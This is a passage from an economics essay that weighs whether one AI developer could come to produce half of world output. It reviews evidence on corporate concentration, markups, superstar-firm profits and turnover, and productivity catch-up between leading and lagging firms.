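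The expansion that Hoberg and Phillips describe was mostly into related markets, so it looks quite unlike one company spreading across the whole economy. Firms expanded mainly by buying other companies and spending on research and development. Hoberg and Phillips found no such role for capital expenditures, such as spending on buildings and machines. In Davidson's scenario, by contrast, the developer has to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns.

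This history could be a poor guide to AI if, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, AI favours companies that work in many fields. A supermarket chain has little to offer a law firm, but one AI model might do legal work, write software and control robots. Ordinary information technology did not have this effect on the typical leading firm, which became narrower up to 2012 even though firms in every industry used the technology.

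### A century of rising top shares

Concentration looks much higher when economists study the whole economy. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. The tax authority had published the number of corporations in each size class and the total they owned or earned. The researchers used these figures to estimate the shares of these totals that belonged to the largest 1% and 0.1% of corporations.

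Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1% of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales were less concentrated, but the top 1% still increased their share from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retailing and wholesaling afterwards. The 100 largest manufacturers held around 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s. The recent rise in retail concentration may therefore be a late case of what happened in manufacturing well before the internet.

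The top 0.1% of corporations is a large group, so its 88% share of corporate assets is not close to a takeover by one firm. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, which put roughly 5,800 in the top 0.1%, compared with about 460 in 1930. The average member's share of corporate assets has fallen from about 0.1% in the early 1930s to about 0.015% now.

The average fell because the group became more than twelve times as large, so the fall doesn't mean that big firms became less dominant. Kwon and colleagues also tracked a fixed number of firms, the 5,000 largest, and their share of sales rose similarly. But an increase in the combined share of 5,000 firms is weak evidence about one firm.

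In two estimates for the United States, it took hundreds of companies, rather than one, to reach about half of the national total. Kwon and colleagues cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's estimate that the 200 largest American corporations outside banking held 49.2% of the assets of all such corporations in 1930. Today, the 1,000 largest American companies take about half of all company revenue, or about 0.05% each on average, according to Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann in *Business Concentration around the World*. The two figures can't show a trend, because one measures assets and the other measures revenue.

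Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in ten other market economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), NBER's summary of their work, reports that the top 1% of firms in Switzerland raised their share of sales from about 50% in the 1960s to nearly 87% by 2020, and that the share in Germany rose from around 50% in the 1930s to about 73%. A trend this widespread is hard to attribute to one country's policies.

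In most of these countries, the 1% of firms with the most workers employed about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century, even as sales became more concentrated. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms expanded by automating, since they can more easily afford the machines. Employment became concentrated along with sales in retailing and wholesaling, where there was less scope for automation.

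To take over the economy, an AI developer would have to grow enormously without hiring in proportion, and large firms have been doing a mild version of that for decades. Kwon and colleagues also suggest that technology may have made large organisations easier to manage, which fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about central control. They think generative AI could continue this trend, but that future technology might eventually make decentralised coordination more efficient.

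### The very largest firms

None of these studies follows the handful of giants that people usually have in mind when they worry about corporate power. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020), in *Some Facts about Dominant Firms*, did so, using American data from 1960 and global data from 1990. Their groups included the 20 largest American firms by sales, the top four in each of 62 American industries, and the 100 largest firms in the world. They report five facts about the previous 20 years:

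- Dominant firms did not increase their market share, which they measured as sales relative to the size of the economy.
- The gap in value between leaders and followers did not widen. The most valuable American firm in an industry was worth about 75% more than the next.
- Dominant firms did not become more productive relative to other firms.
- Productivity gains inside these firms had once added about half a percentage point a year to national productivity growth. That contribution fell to roughly zero.
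- Their total contribution to productivity growth, which also counts the effect of workers moving to them from less productive firms, fell by about 40%.

The first fact depends on a correction for foreign sales. Many studies divide a company's worldwide sales by the GDP of its home country. If an American company opens shops in India, this ratio rises even if its American sales stay the same. Gutiérrez and Philippon argue that economists should compare domestic sales with domestic GDP, or worldwide sales with world GDP.

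They illustrate this with AT&T and Apple. In 1987, the telephone company AT&T had sales equal to 1.05% of US GDP, almost all of them in the US. Apple's sales in 2017 were equal to 1.18% of US GDP, but more than half were abroad. Its American sales came to only 0.5% of US GDP, about half of AT&T's share in 1987.

With this correction, the largest American firms' domestic sales have stayed at roughly the same share of GDP for 40 years, with a peak in the late 1970s. The sales of the world's largest firms grew faster than the world economy in the late 1990s, but since 2000 they have grown at the same rate or slightly slower.

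A developer could take over the world economy through sales in any country, so we should compare its worldwide sales with world GDP. The sales of the world's largest companies did not increase relative to world GDP between 2000 and the late 2010s, a period that included most of the rise of Google, Amazon and Facebook.

### Why the studies disagree

These findings seem to conflict, but the researchers studied different groups of firms and compared them with different totals.

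| Study | Firms measured | Compared with | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Top 4 and top 20 in each of 676 US industries | Sales of the industry | Rising, 1982–2012 |
| ITIF | Top 4 in each of 889 US industries | Sales of the industry | Almost flat, 2017–2022 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Top 1% and 0.1% of US corporations | All corporate assets or sales | Rising, 1918–2018 |
| Gutiérrez and Philippon | Small groups of giants, such as the world's top 100 | US or world GDP | Flat or slightly falling since 2000 |

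Thousands of fairly large firms can take sales share from small ones while the top 20 firms' share does not rise. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a few giants tend to find weaker trends in concentration than their own study does. They cite an earlier observation that being relatively large has benefits, but that people may exaggerate the advantages of giant size.

Specialisation can also raise concentration in every industry without making any company larger. Suppose two industries have sales of $100 billion each, and two companies each sell $20 billion in each industry, giving them 20% shares. They then swap divisions, so that each sells $40 billion in one industry and nothing in the other. The largest firm's share of each industry doubles to 40%, but each company's total sales are still $40 billion. This is an extreme version of what Autor and colleagues found when they counted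 the industries in which leading firms operate.

Measures of concentration also depend on the data used. Many researchers use the accounts of listed companies because census records on individual firms are confidential. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2023) compared concentration ratios from the two sources for 1997 to 2017 and found that the correlation across industries was generally below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Data on listed companies are therefore a poor guide to concentration within an industry, since many of its firms may be private or foreign. They are a better guide to the world's largest companies, most of which are listed. Gutiérrez and Philippon also added large private American firms to their data.

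Some disagreement remains. Autor and colleagues also found that, among the 500 largest listed American firms, the top 50 increased their share of the group's sales from 41% in 1999 to 48% in 2015. They counted worldwide sales, so part of this increase may reflect growth abroad, but only if the top 50 expanded abroad faster than the other 450. Sales may therefore have shifted modestly towards the top 50 within this group, even if those firms did not outgrow the world economy.

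### How far one company is from half of world output

Apple's worldwide sales in 2017, a rough measure of how large a superstar firm has become, equaled 1.18% of US GDP. That is about 0.3% of gross world product, since the United States produces about a quarter of world output. Even a company with $1 trillion of sales in 2026 would have sales equal to only about 0.8% of gross world product. Its share of world output would be smaller, since a company's sales exceed its value added.

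Even if all of Apple's sales had been its own value added, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would have had to double between eight and nine times for Apple to produce half of world output. The world's largest firms have not doubled their own ratio even once since 2000.

Complete control of a technology sector would not be enough for a takeover either. According to the US Census Bureau, the 50 largest firms in the American information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and web search, had $1.3 trillion of the sector's $2.2 trillion in revenue in 2022. A single firm with all $2.2 trillion would have been larger than any before it, but a takeover in 2026 would require about $64 trillion of value added. The developer would have to take over work that other sectors do now, such as health care, construction and transport.

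Concentration within industries can still be useful evidence about the early stages of that process. It suggests that the most productive firms can gain market share for decades with relatively few workers. Large firms have also become harder to displace. Autor and colleagues report that 66% of the 500 largest listed American firms in 2000 had been in the top 500 five years earlier, and that by 2015 the figure was 82%. A developer that became a superstar firm might therefore remain one for a long time.

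But each industry can have a different leader, so to detect a takeover in progress, economists would need to track individual companies across industries and countries and compare their value added with gross world product. A company growing faster than the world economy would pass 1%, 5% and 20% of gross world product before reaching half, so its rise would be visible in these figures long before then. If its output doubled every month, however, the warning would last less than a year, and a census taken every five years could miss it.

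## How large and how lasting the biggest companies' profits have been

Profits matter more than sales in the takeover argument because a company can have enormous sales and little money left to pay for expansion. The leading AI developer could also borrow or sell shares, but only while lenders and investors expect large profits later.

### The rise in markups and profit rates

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) provides the best-known estimates of American markups, based on the accounts of listed companies from 1955 to 2016. The average markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup did not change. The average rose because some firms' markups rose sharply and because firms with high markups gained sales from the others.

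Some of the extra money went on overhead, the costs a firm pays however much it sells, such as running a head office. Overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total costs. The profit rate, the share of sales left after all costs, including overhead and capital, still rose from about 1% to about 8%.

Fernald and colleagues (2025) give a relation between the markup and the profit rate that we can write as

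profit rate = 1 − (average cost / marginal cost) / markup

where marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. A firm with a markup of 1.6 makes a profit of 8% if its average cost is about 1.47 times its marginal cost. An AI developer with a markup of 5 loses 20 cents on every dollar of sales if its average cost per query, including training, is six times its marginal cost.

Profit rates also determine how much a company must sell to earn windfall profits. At a profit rate of 8%, a company would need sales of about $16 trillion, or about half of US GDP, to reach the 2026 threshold of $1.28 trillion. At a profit rate of 50%, it would need sales of $2.6 trillion.

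### Better technology or weaker competition

Leading firms might earn more because they have gained a technical lead or because they face fewer competitors. In *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy* (2026), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey try to separate these causes with a model of the US economy from 1980 to 2023. Firms in the model differ in productivity, pay a fixed cost to operate, and compete in many small markets.

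In an earlier version, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) describe the method in detail. They took markups and fixed costs from listed companies' accounts, and the job reallocation rate (jobs that firms create and destroy, as a share of all jobs) from census data. Three changes in the model can each raise markups, but they affect fixed costs and job reallocation differently.

| Change in the model | Markups | Job reallocation | Fixed costs as a share of total costs |
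|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer potential competitors | Rise | Falls | Fall |
| Larger productivity differences between firms | Rise | Rises | Fall |
| Higher fixed costs | Rise | Rises | Rise |

Between 1980 and 2016, average markups rose by about 33 percentage points, job reallocation fell by about 10 points, and fixed costs took a larger share of total costs. No single change explains this pattern. Fewer competitors alone would have cut job reallocation by about 25 points and raised markups by only 4. The 2026 paper, which uses data to 2023, also finds that all three changes are needed to explain what happened.

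A firm's markup in the model depends on its market share. A firm that maximises its profits sets

markup = e / (e − 1)

where e is the percentage by which its sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. Customers switch easily between brands of soft drink, so e is 5.75 for a firm with a tiny share of its market, and its markup is about 1.2. They are much less willing to replace soft drinks with detergent, so e is only 1.2 for a firm that has the whole market, and its markup is 6. These are the 2021 estimates for a typical market. An AI developer with a frontier monopoly could charge that much only if its customers found older models a very poor substitute.

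*Welfare gains from top firms' productivity substantially reduced* (Horwich, 2026), a summary from the Minneapolis Fed, reports that US output in 2023 was 6% lower, and welfare 5% lower, than if the market structure of 1980 had persisted. Americans still became richer over the period. The 2021 version estimated losses up to 2016 of 10% of output and 9% of welfare. The output figure combined a 5% gain from better technology with a 15% loss from the higher markups of dominant firms. The later estimates are much smaller, so it seems wise to treat both sets as rough.

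The takeover argument depends on a leading firm turning better technology into profit instead of lower prices, and Horwich describes superstar firms as increasingly doing this. But the missing 6% of output is a loss to the whole economy, not profit that any company earned. The firms with higher markups were leaders in many separate markets. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create, so their share could grow considerably and still be small.

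*Rising Market Power*, a survey of research on particular industries, supports the emphasis on technology, concluding that changes over decades came mostly from technological advances. The link to job reallocation looks weaker. In *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, Albrecht and Decker (2026) found no systematic tendency for firm entry and job reallocation to fall more in industries where markups rose more. The model can accommodate this, since two of its three changes raise markups and job reallocation together. But if a loss of competitors had been the main force, the pattern should probably have been visible in the industries that lost them.

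### Which costs count as variable

Nobody observes marginal cost directly, so economists infer markups from company accounts:

markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on a variable input

A variable input is one the firm can adjust freely as its output changes. The 2020 study measured it by the cost of goods sold, an accounting category covering materials, production wages and similar expenses. The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the variable input.

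The main objection, from the economist James Traina, is that selling and administrative expenses are partly variable too. A company that wants to sell more may need more salespeople as well as more materials. Suppose a firm sells a product for $15 in both 1980 and 2016. In 1980 it spends $11 making each one and $2 selling it, and in 2016 it spends $9 and $4. Sales divided by production costs rise from 1.36 to 1.67, which looks like a large increase in market power, but sales divided by both costs stay at 1.15. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) counts both as variable and finds much lower markups than the 2020 study.

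De Loecker and colleagues reply that the profit rate rose. That measure subtracts production, overhead and capital costs, so it doesn't matter which category an expense belongs to. Their reply is useful for judging how much a leading company can spend, but it doesn't settle whether the average markup really reached 61%.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the 2020 study, object instead to its data. They found that the study's code had dropped 27% of the available observations, which the published article did not mention. Many of the dropped firms, including Ford, Delta Airlines and Citigroup in some years, had not reported selling and administrative expenses separately. When the dropped firms are included, nearly all of the rise in markups comes from finance and insurance.

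The figures for financial companies are suspect because the database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. On this basis, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only slightly, from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

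De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied that a few small drug companies with very low sales had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got almost the same result. Their argument seems stronger, since a rise across the economy should not depend on how one treats a single industry.

In the fuller data, sales still moved towards firms with high markups, and the highest markups still rose, though the rise in the top tenth was about half the original estimate. The average existing firm's markup fell. So there is fairly good evidence that a minority of firms gained power over their customers, but much weaker evidence that firms in general did.

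The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, describe a markup estimated in this way as a residual, meaning that it includes any errors in the researcher's measurements or model. Small differences in method can therefore produce a sharp rise in markups or none from the same data. The 2026 model by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey takes markups as an input, so if markups rose less than they assume, their estimates of lost output and welfare are probably too high.

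### How often the most profitable firms lose their place

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, avoided markups. It studied 5,750 of the world's largest companies, public and private, from 1994 to 2016. Each had yearly revenue above $1 billion, and together they made 65% of the world's corporate earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It ranked them by economic profit:

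economic profit = invested capital × (return on capital − cost of capital)

The cost of capital is the return lenders and shareholders could expect on investments of similar risk. A company with $100 billion of capital, a 15% return on it and an 8% cost of capital has an economic profit of $7 billion. If it earned only 6%, it would have an economic loss of $2 billion, even though its ordinary accounts would show a profit.

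The top 10% of companies took 80% of all positive economic profit, and the top 1%, fewer than 60 companies, took 36%. Most of the others had economic profits near zero on average, while the bottom 10% lost about as much as the top 10% gained. After adjusting for inflation, the average company in the top 10% made 1.6 times as much economic profit as one did 20 years earlier.

These shares are very unequal, but they belong to a large group of firms. McKinsey counts 575 superstar firms in the top 10%, with combined pre-tax earnings of $3.5 trillion, or about $6 billion each. To reach the windfall threshold in 2026, one company would need to earn more than a third of that combined total.

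Nearly half of the superstar firms fell out of the top 10% in each business cycle, which McKinsey treats as roughly a decade. Of those, 40% fell to the bottom 10%. Turnover was higher in the top 1%, where two-thirds of the companies had entered it during the latest cycle. About 60% of superstar firms from emerging economies lost their place, compared with 40% of those from developed economies. After allowing for mergers, McKinsey found no general decline in turnover.

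Autor and colleagues found that large American firms became harder to displace, but they ranked firms by sales, and a firm can keep its sales while losing its profits. In McKinsey's data, the bottom 10% of firms had as much revenue as the superstars and more invested capital. An AI developer could therefore remain one of the world's largest companies by sales long after losing the profits it needed to expand.

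If every superstar firm had the same 50% chance of keeping its place through each cycle, only one in eight would last for three cycles, though long-established leaders may be safer. That rate of turnover would be a serious obstacle to a takeover that needed several decades, but a much smaller one to a fast takeover. Many superstar firms have kept their place for seven years, which is long enough for a developer with 1% of world output to reach half if its output doubled every year relative to the rest of the world's.

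McKinsey's data end in 2016, before the AI boom. There are some signs that competition has weakened since 1980. According to Horwich, the 2026 model implies a steep fall in the effective number of competitors in the average market by 2023. But this model estimate doesn't show whether the most profitable firms of 2016 were still the most profitable in 2023.

### The largest profits compared with the world economy

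Four of the most profitable technology companies each earned roughly a tenth of the windfall threshold in their 2025 accounts. The table compares their net income (profit after tax) with the World Bank's figure for gross world product in 2025, $118.35 trillion. Nvidia's financial year ended in January 2026.

| Company | Year ending | Net income | Share of gross world product | Increase needed to reach 1% |
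|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $132 billion | 0.11% | 9 times |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $120 billion | 0.10% | 10 times |
| Apple | September 2025 | $112 billion | 0.09% | 11 times |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $102 billion | 0.09% | 12 times |

The Windfall Clause counts profits before income tax, which would raise these figures by roughly a fifth, but none of the four companies would reach 0.15% of gross world product. Their combined net income was about $466 billion, or 0.4% of gross world product, so a merger of all four would still have fallen well short of the threshold. A company that in 2026 made three times Alphabet's 2025 profit would earn less than a third of that year's threshold.

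Nvidia shows how fast profits can grow. It designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and its net income rose 27-fold in three years, from $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023 to $120 billion. Another tenfold increase would take it to the threshold. But growth slowed from almost sevenfold in the first of those three years to about 65% in the last. If net income kept growing by 65% a year, it would reach the threshold in four to five years, or slightly later if the world economy grew as well.

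So far, the largest profits from AI have gone to Nvidia, which sells to the competing developers. Alphabet develops leading AI models itself, but it still earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI, which has no such older business, was losing money.

If Alphabet paid nothing to its shareholders, it would need about seven and a half years of its 2025 profits to buy the $1 trillion of physical capital that Davidson's company starts with. It could buy it sooner by borrowing. But outside investors could hardly pay for the monthly doublings that follow, since the second doubling alone adds $2 trillion.

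### Why rising technology margins do not show what AI earns

In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared seven large technology companies (Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta) with the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven but flat at the other companies, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Slok concluded that AI had produced no financial payoff outside the technology sector.

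The seven companies' results are weak evidence that a takeover has begun, with AI making a few companies richer while everyone else stands still. The seven also sell phones, advertising, cars and groceries, and most of them were very profitable before the AI boom. Investors grouped them together because their shares had done so well, and almost any group chosen that way will look better than the rest of the market, whatever made its members successful.

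Accounting rules also raise the group's margins during a building boom. For example, if Nvidia spends $3 billion making chips and sells them to Amazon for $10 billion, it records a $7 billion profit immediately. If Amazon expects to use the chips for five years, it records only $2 billion of their cost in the first year and the other $8 billion over the next four. The two companies' combined profit therefore rises by $5 billion in the first year, even if no customer has yet paid for any AI. Over the full five years, they make a combined profit only if Amazon's customers pay more than the $3 billion spent making the chips plus the cost of running them.

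AI may still be useful in other industries where margins are flat. If every bank used AI to cut costs and competition forced them all to cut their fees, customers would gain and the banks' margins would stay the same. Revenue per worker might not rise either, because each worker would serve more customers at lower prices. To measure AI's contribution, economists would need to separate AI products from the rest of each company's business, or compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

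The research firm Gartner estimates that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to TechSpot. A write-down records that an asset is worth less than the value in a company's accounts. Some of today's high margins would then turn out to have been costs that the buyers of the infrastructure had not yet recorded. Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects the investment to pay off in higher productivity and profits across the economy.

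## How far other firms lag behind the most productive

High profits would let an AI developer expand, but it could outgrow the rest of the economy only if other firms failed to catch up. After 2000, the most productive firms in each industry pulled away from the others, which became slower to catch up. But there are many of these leaders, and most are medium-sized, so their success is weak evidence that one firm could dominate.

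### The gap since 2000

The main evidence comes from *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019). The paper uses company accounts for 1997 to 2014 from 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and leaves out farming, finance and very small firms. In each industry and year, it classes the most productive 5% of firms as frontier firms and the rest as laggards. A firm could therefore be at the frontier one year and below it the next.

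Their simplest measure is labour productivity, or value added per worker. The table shows its average growth from 2001 to 2013.

| Sector | Frontier firms, per year | Laggard firms, per year | Frontier's gain on laggards over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

By 2013, frontier firms produced three to four times as much per worker as laggards in the same industry.

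A firm can raise its output per worker just by buying more machines. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues also estimated multifactor productivity (MFP), which is the output that a firm's labour and capital do not account for:

ln MFP = ln(value added) − a × ln(capital) − b × ln(employees)

Here a and b are the percentages by which value added rises when a firm uses 1% more capital or 1% more labour. If two bakeries have the same ovens and number of staff, but one produces 20% more value, its MFP is 20% higher. The gap in MFP widened about as much as the gap in labour productivity, so extra machines do not explain the divergence. Company accounts leave out some intangible capital, such as brands and staff training, which may explain part of it.

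The gap widened fastest in data services, an industry that includes web portals, data processing and hosting. Google belongs to it.

| Sector | Widening of the MFP gap, per year | Years for the frontier's lead to double |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.0% | 35 |
| Services other than data services | 2.9% | 24 |
| Data services | 5.5% | 13 |

The difference between manufacturing and ordinary services disappeared when Andrews and colleagues let the number of frontier firms vary with the size of the sample. The faster divergence in data services remained, but that result is based on only about 3,100 yearly observations of firms, out of some 870,000 in the whole study.

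In data services, the top 2% of firms also pulled away from the firms just below them within the frontier, by about 2% a year in MFP. This did not happen in manufacturing and hardly happened in services as a whole. It is the study's closest example of a few firms coming to dominate an industry. Even so, a lead that doubles every 13 years grows far more slowly than the yearly or monthly doublings in the takeover argument.

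Frontier firms also gained sales from laggards, most of all in information and communication services, but their workforces grew no faster.

### Higher prices or better methods

These measures of productivity are based on revenue, because company accounts rarely record prices. A firm that raises its prices by 10% without losing customers therefore looks more productive, even if it has become no more efficient. To separate the effect of prices from that of efficiency, Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's markup and subtracted it from its MFP.

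Rising markups at frontier firms explained less than a third of the productivity divergence in services, and did not explain it in manufacturing. Much of the rise in services markups reversed after the 2008 financial crisis, but the productivity gap remained. Most of the divergence therefore seems to come from better technology and management.

Critics of De Loecker and colleagues could reasonably have some doubts about these markups too, because the estimates also come from company accounts and depend on which costs are treated as variable. Andrews and colleagues used employment as the variable input. They found a similar divergence when they used materials instead in the 18 countries with suitable data, so the choice of input is less likely to have produced the result.

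### Hundreds of leaders, most of them medium-sized

A typical industry in the study had about 80 frontier firms, and the largest industries, such as retailing and construction, had 400 to 500. When firms are ranked by multifactor productivity (MFP), the average frontier firm in manufacturing had 74 employees and revenue of about $50 million in 2013, and the average frontier firm in services had 53 employees and revenue of $5 million. Frontier services firms did not employ significantly more people than laggards.

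Andrews and colleagues name Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as frontier firms, but the 2013 averages cannot include all four at their full size. The 1,244 frontier firms behind those averages had combined revenue of only about $38 billion, much less than Apple alone sells in a year. The study is therefore better evidence about well-run medium-sized firms than about the giants that people fear.

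Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, avoided missing small firms by using official records that cover nearly every firm in 13 countries. They defined the frontier as the most productive 10% of firms in each country and industry. The average frontier firm had 26 employees when they ranked firms by labour productivity and 57 by multifactor productivity (MFP). In a typical industry, frontier firms together produced between a third and a half of value added.

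A firm can therefore lead its market in productivity without having a large share of it. A firm of 50 engineers, for example, may earn more per head than any competitor but have a tiny market share because it cannot find more engineers as good or because its customers are all nearby. An AI developer might escape those limits by running more copies of its model, but the productivity data cannot show whether it would, because most of the firms at the frontier faced such limits.

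Membership of the frontier also changes quickly. In services, 48% of frontier firms in 2001–2003 had been at the frontier a year earlier, compared with 55% in 2011–2013, so leaders had become harder to dislodge. Turnover is still much faster than among McKinsey's superstar firms, about half of which lost their place over a whole business cycle. This is partly because one year's productivity is a noisy measure, and a firm near the cut-off can cross it by winning or losing a single contract.

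### Measuring how fast laggards catch up

To measure how much laggards gain from copying, economists test whether firms further behind the frontier grow faster. Andrews and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

growth of a firm's MFP = δ × gap + γ × growth of the frontier + other factors

The gap is the previous year's difference between the logarithm of the frontier's MFP and that of the firm's MFP. The other factors include the firm's size, age, industry and country. The catch-up rate, δ, is the share of the gap that a firm closes in a year if nothing else changes.

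A half-life is easier to picture. It is the time a firm would take to close half the gap if the frontier stood still:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − δ)

The catch-up rate fell from 0.147 in the late 1990s to 0.106 in 2010–2014, so the half-life rose by almost two years.

| Measure of productivity | Catch-up rate, 1998–2000 | Half-life | Catch-up rate, 2010–2014 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFP | 0.147 | 4.4 years | 0.106 | 6.2 years |
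| MFP corrected for markups | 0.191 | 3.3 years | 0.104 | 6.3 years |

Most of the slowdown in the main measure had happened by 2007, so the financial crisis cannot be its main cause.

In reality the frontier keeps moving. If its productivity grows faster than a laggard's would without any copying, the gap eventually settles at the point where copying just offsets the difference in growth. In logarithms, that gap is

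long-run gap = g / δ

where g is the difference in yearly growth. If g is 3%, the leader ends up 23% ahead with the old catch-up rate and 33% ahead with the new one. Actual gaps are much wider, partly because some firms have bad years and new firms often start out unproductive.

The catch-up rate would matter far more if a leader grew as fast as the takeover argument supposes. Suppose the leader's productivity doubled every year while a laggard's grew only through copying. The leader would end up about 110 times as productive as the laggard at the catch-up rate of the late 1990s, and about 690 times as productive at the rate of 2010–2014. These figures are not forecasts, because the rates come from human managers and engineers copying one another, and AI might speed up copying as well as invention. But they show why Davidson's dispute with his readers about the speed of copying is so important.

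### The slowest firms

Andrews and colleagues call every firm below the top 5% a laggard, even though many of these firms are quite successful. Berlingieri and colleagues use the word only for the least productive 40% of firms in each country and industry. In a typical industry, these firms employ almost 30% of workers but produce less than 12% of output.

Berlingieri and colleagues found that lagging firms gain on the most productive firms in their own country, closing about 19% of the gap in labour productivity and 13% of the gap in multifactor productivity each year. Younger laggards catch up faster. Many of the least productive firms are new businesses that are still learning, so their low productivity is often temporary.

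Catch-up is slower in industries that rely heavily on digital technology. Laggards in these industries close about 9% of the MFP gap in a year, compared with 17% in other industries. At those rates, halving the gap takes about seven years in digital industries and less than four in the others. Berlingieri and colleagues found the same pattern using several other measures, including spending on software and the share of hours worked by highly skilled staff. The pattern also held when they left out the industries that produce digital technology.

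Some of this apparent catching up may be recovery from bad luck. A firm that loses a big customer one year and replaces it the next will grow quickly from a low base without copying anyone. To reduce this problem, Berlingieri and colleagues measured growth over periods of up to five years, and their main results held. But they could follow only firms that survived, so their catch-up rates leave out laggards that closed without catching up.

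Neither study measures how quickly the second-best firm copies the best. A developer's closest rivals are other AI developers with similar staff and equipment, and they may catch up in months. The half-lives of four to seven years are more useful for judging how long ordinary firms will take to make good use of AI.

### Why good methods stay inside a few firms

New technologies now reach most countries sooner than they used to, but fewer firms within each country adopt them. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri documented both trends, according to Andrews and colleagues. For example, a new kind of software might reach Portugal within a year of its launch in California, but many Portuguese firms might still not be using it a decade later.

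Berlingieri and colleagues looked for obstacles that could explain slow catch-up in digital industries. Laggards in these industries were further behind where more workers had qualifications that did not match their jobs, and where small firms paid much higher interest than large ones. Laggards caught up faster in countries where the government funded more business research. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a firm needs skilled people and money before it can use what others have discovered.

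Renting technology did not remove these obstacles. Large firms took up cloud computing faster than small ones, even though it lets a small firm pay for computing power as it uses it instead of buying its own machines. Laggards also caught up more slowly in industries that bought more digital services. A firm that rents computing power still needs good data, a fast connection and someone who knows how to use it, and the same is probably true of a firm that rents an AI model.

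Restrictive regulation also seems to have widened the gap. Andrews and colleagues studied ten service industries in 14 countries, using an OECD index of rules that limit competition, such as restrictions on who may open a shop or offer legal advice. The gap between a country's firms and the global frontier widened more where governments had loosened these rules less. In legal and accounting services it widened by 3.8% a year, and they estimate that reform as rapid as in telecommunications would have reduced that by 1.7 percentage points. Across the five service industries for which they made this estimate, slow reform accounted for about 40% of the widening.

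The direction of causation is uncertain, because weak firms may lobby for protection. So Andrews and colleagues also predicted each country's reforms from reforms in the same industry elsewhere, which the country's own firms could hardly have influenced. This made the estimated effect larger but less precise. The 40% figure is still only a rough guide, because it assumes that accountants would respond to competition much as telephone companies did.

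Rules of this kind leave many unproductive firms in place, which increases an AI developer's potential advantage. But a rule that keeps new law firms out of the market can also keep out a developer that wants to sell legal advice.

Weaker diffusion may also lead the top firms to invest less. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates found that a decline in the spread of knowledge from leaders to laggards was the most powerful single explanation for several trends, including slow productivity growth, rising concentration and fewer young firms. In Berlingieri and colleagues' account of Akcigit and Ates's work, both groups invest less, laggards because they have little hope of catching up and leaders because they have little fear of being caught.

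This is a problem for the takeover argument, which assumes that the leader reinvests everything it earns in widening its lead. A monopolist that feels secure might prefer to slow down and collect its profits. The argument is more plausible for a developer that still fears its rivals, but a developer with close rivals does not have a monopoly on frontier AI.

Andrews and colleagues found that productivity grew more slowly in industries where the gap widened more, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at the average rate of divergence. Leaders pulled ahead partly because the other firms had almost stopped improving. A firm can gain share in a stagnant economy, but the data show no sign of the accelerating growth that Davidson's scenario requires.

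### How unevenly firms use AI

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because a small company can rent the same model as a large one. But so far, some firms use it far more than others. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report on the company's business customers, ranks them each month by how many tokens (small pieces of text, often parts of words) OpenAI's models produce per active user.

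In January 2026, the top 10% of customers used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as customers in the middle of the ranking, and by June they used 8.3 times as many. This gap doubled about every three months, while the productivity gap in data services took 13 years to double.

The comparison is much less dramatic than it looks, because firms that use AI more are not necessarily more productive. OpenAI ranks firms by AI use alone and calls the top tenth "frontier firms". It also makes a new ranking every month, so the top tenth in June may be largely different firms from the top tenth in January.

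Customers' move from ChatGPT, which mostly answers questions, to Codex, an agent that can edit files and carry out long tasks by itself, may explain much of the increase. By June, Codex produced 64% of the tokens business customers used across the two products. An agent may write thousands of tokens while it tests and corrects its work, so a firm that switches early will rise sharply in the ranking whether or not the results are good.

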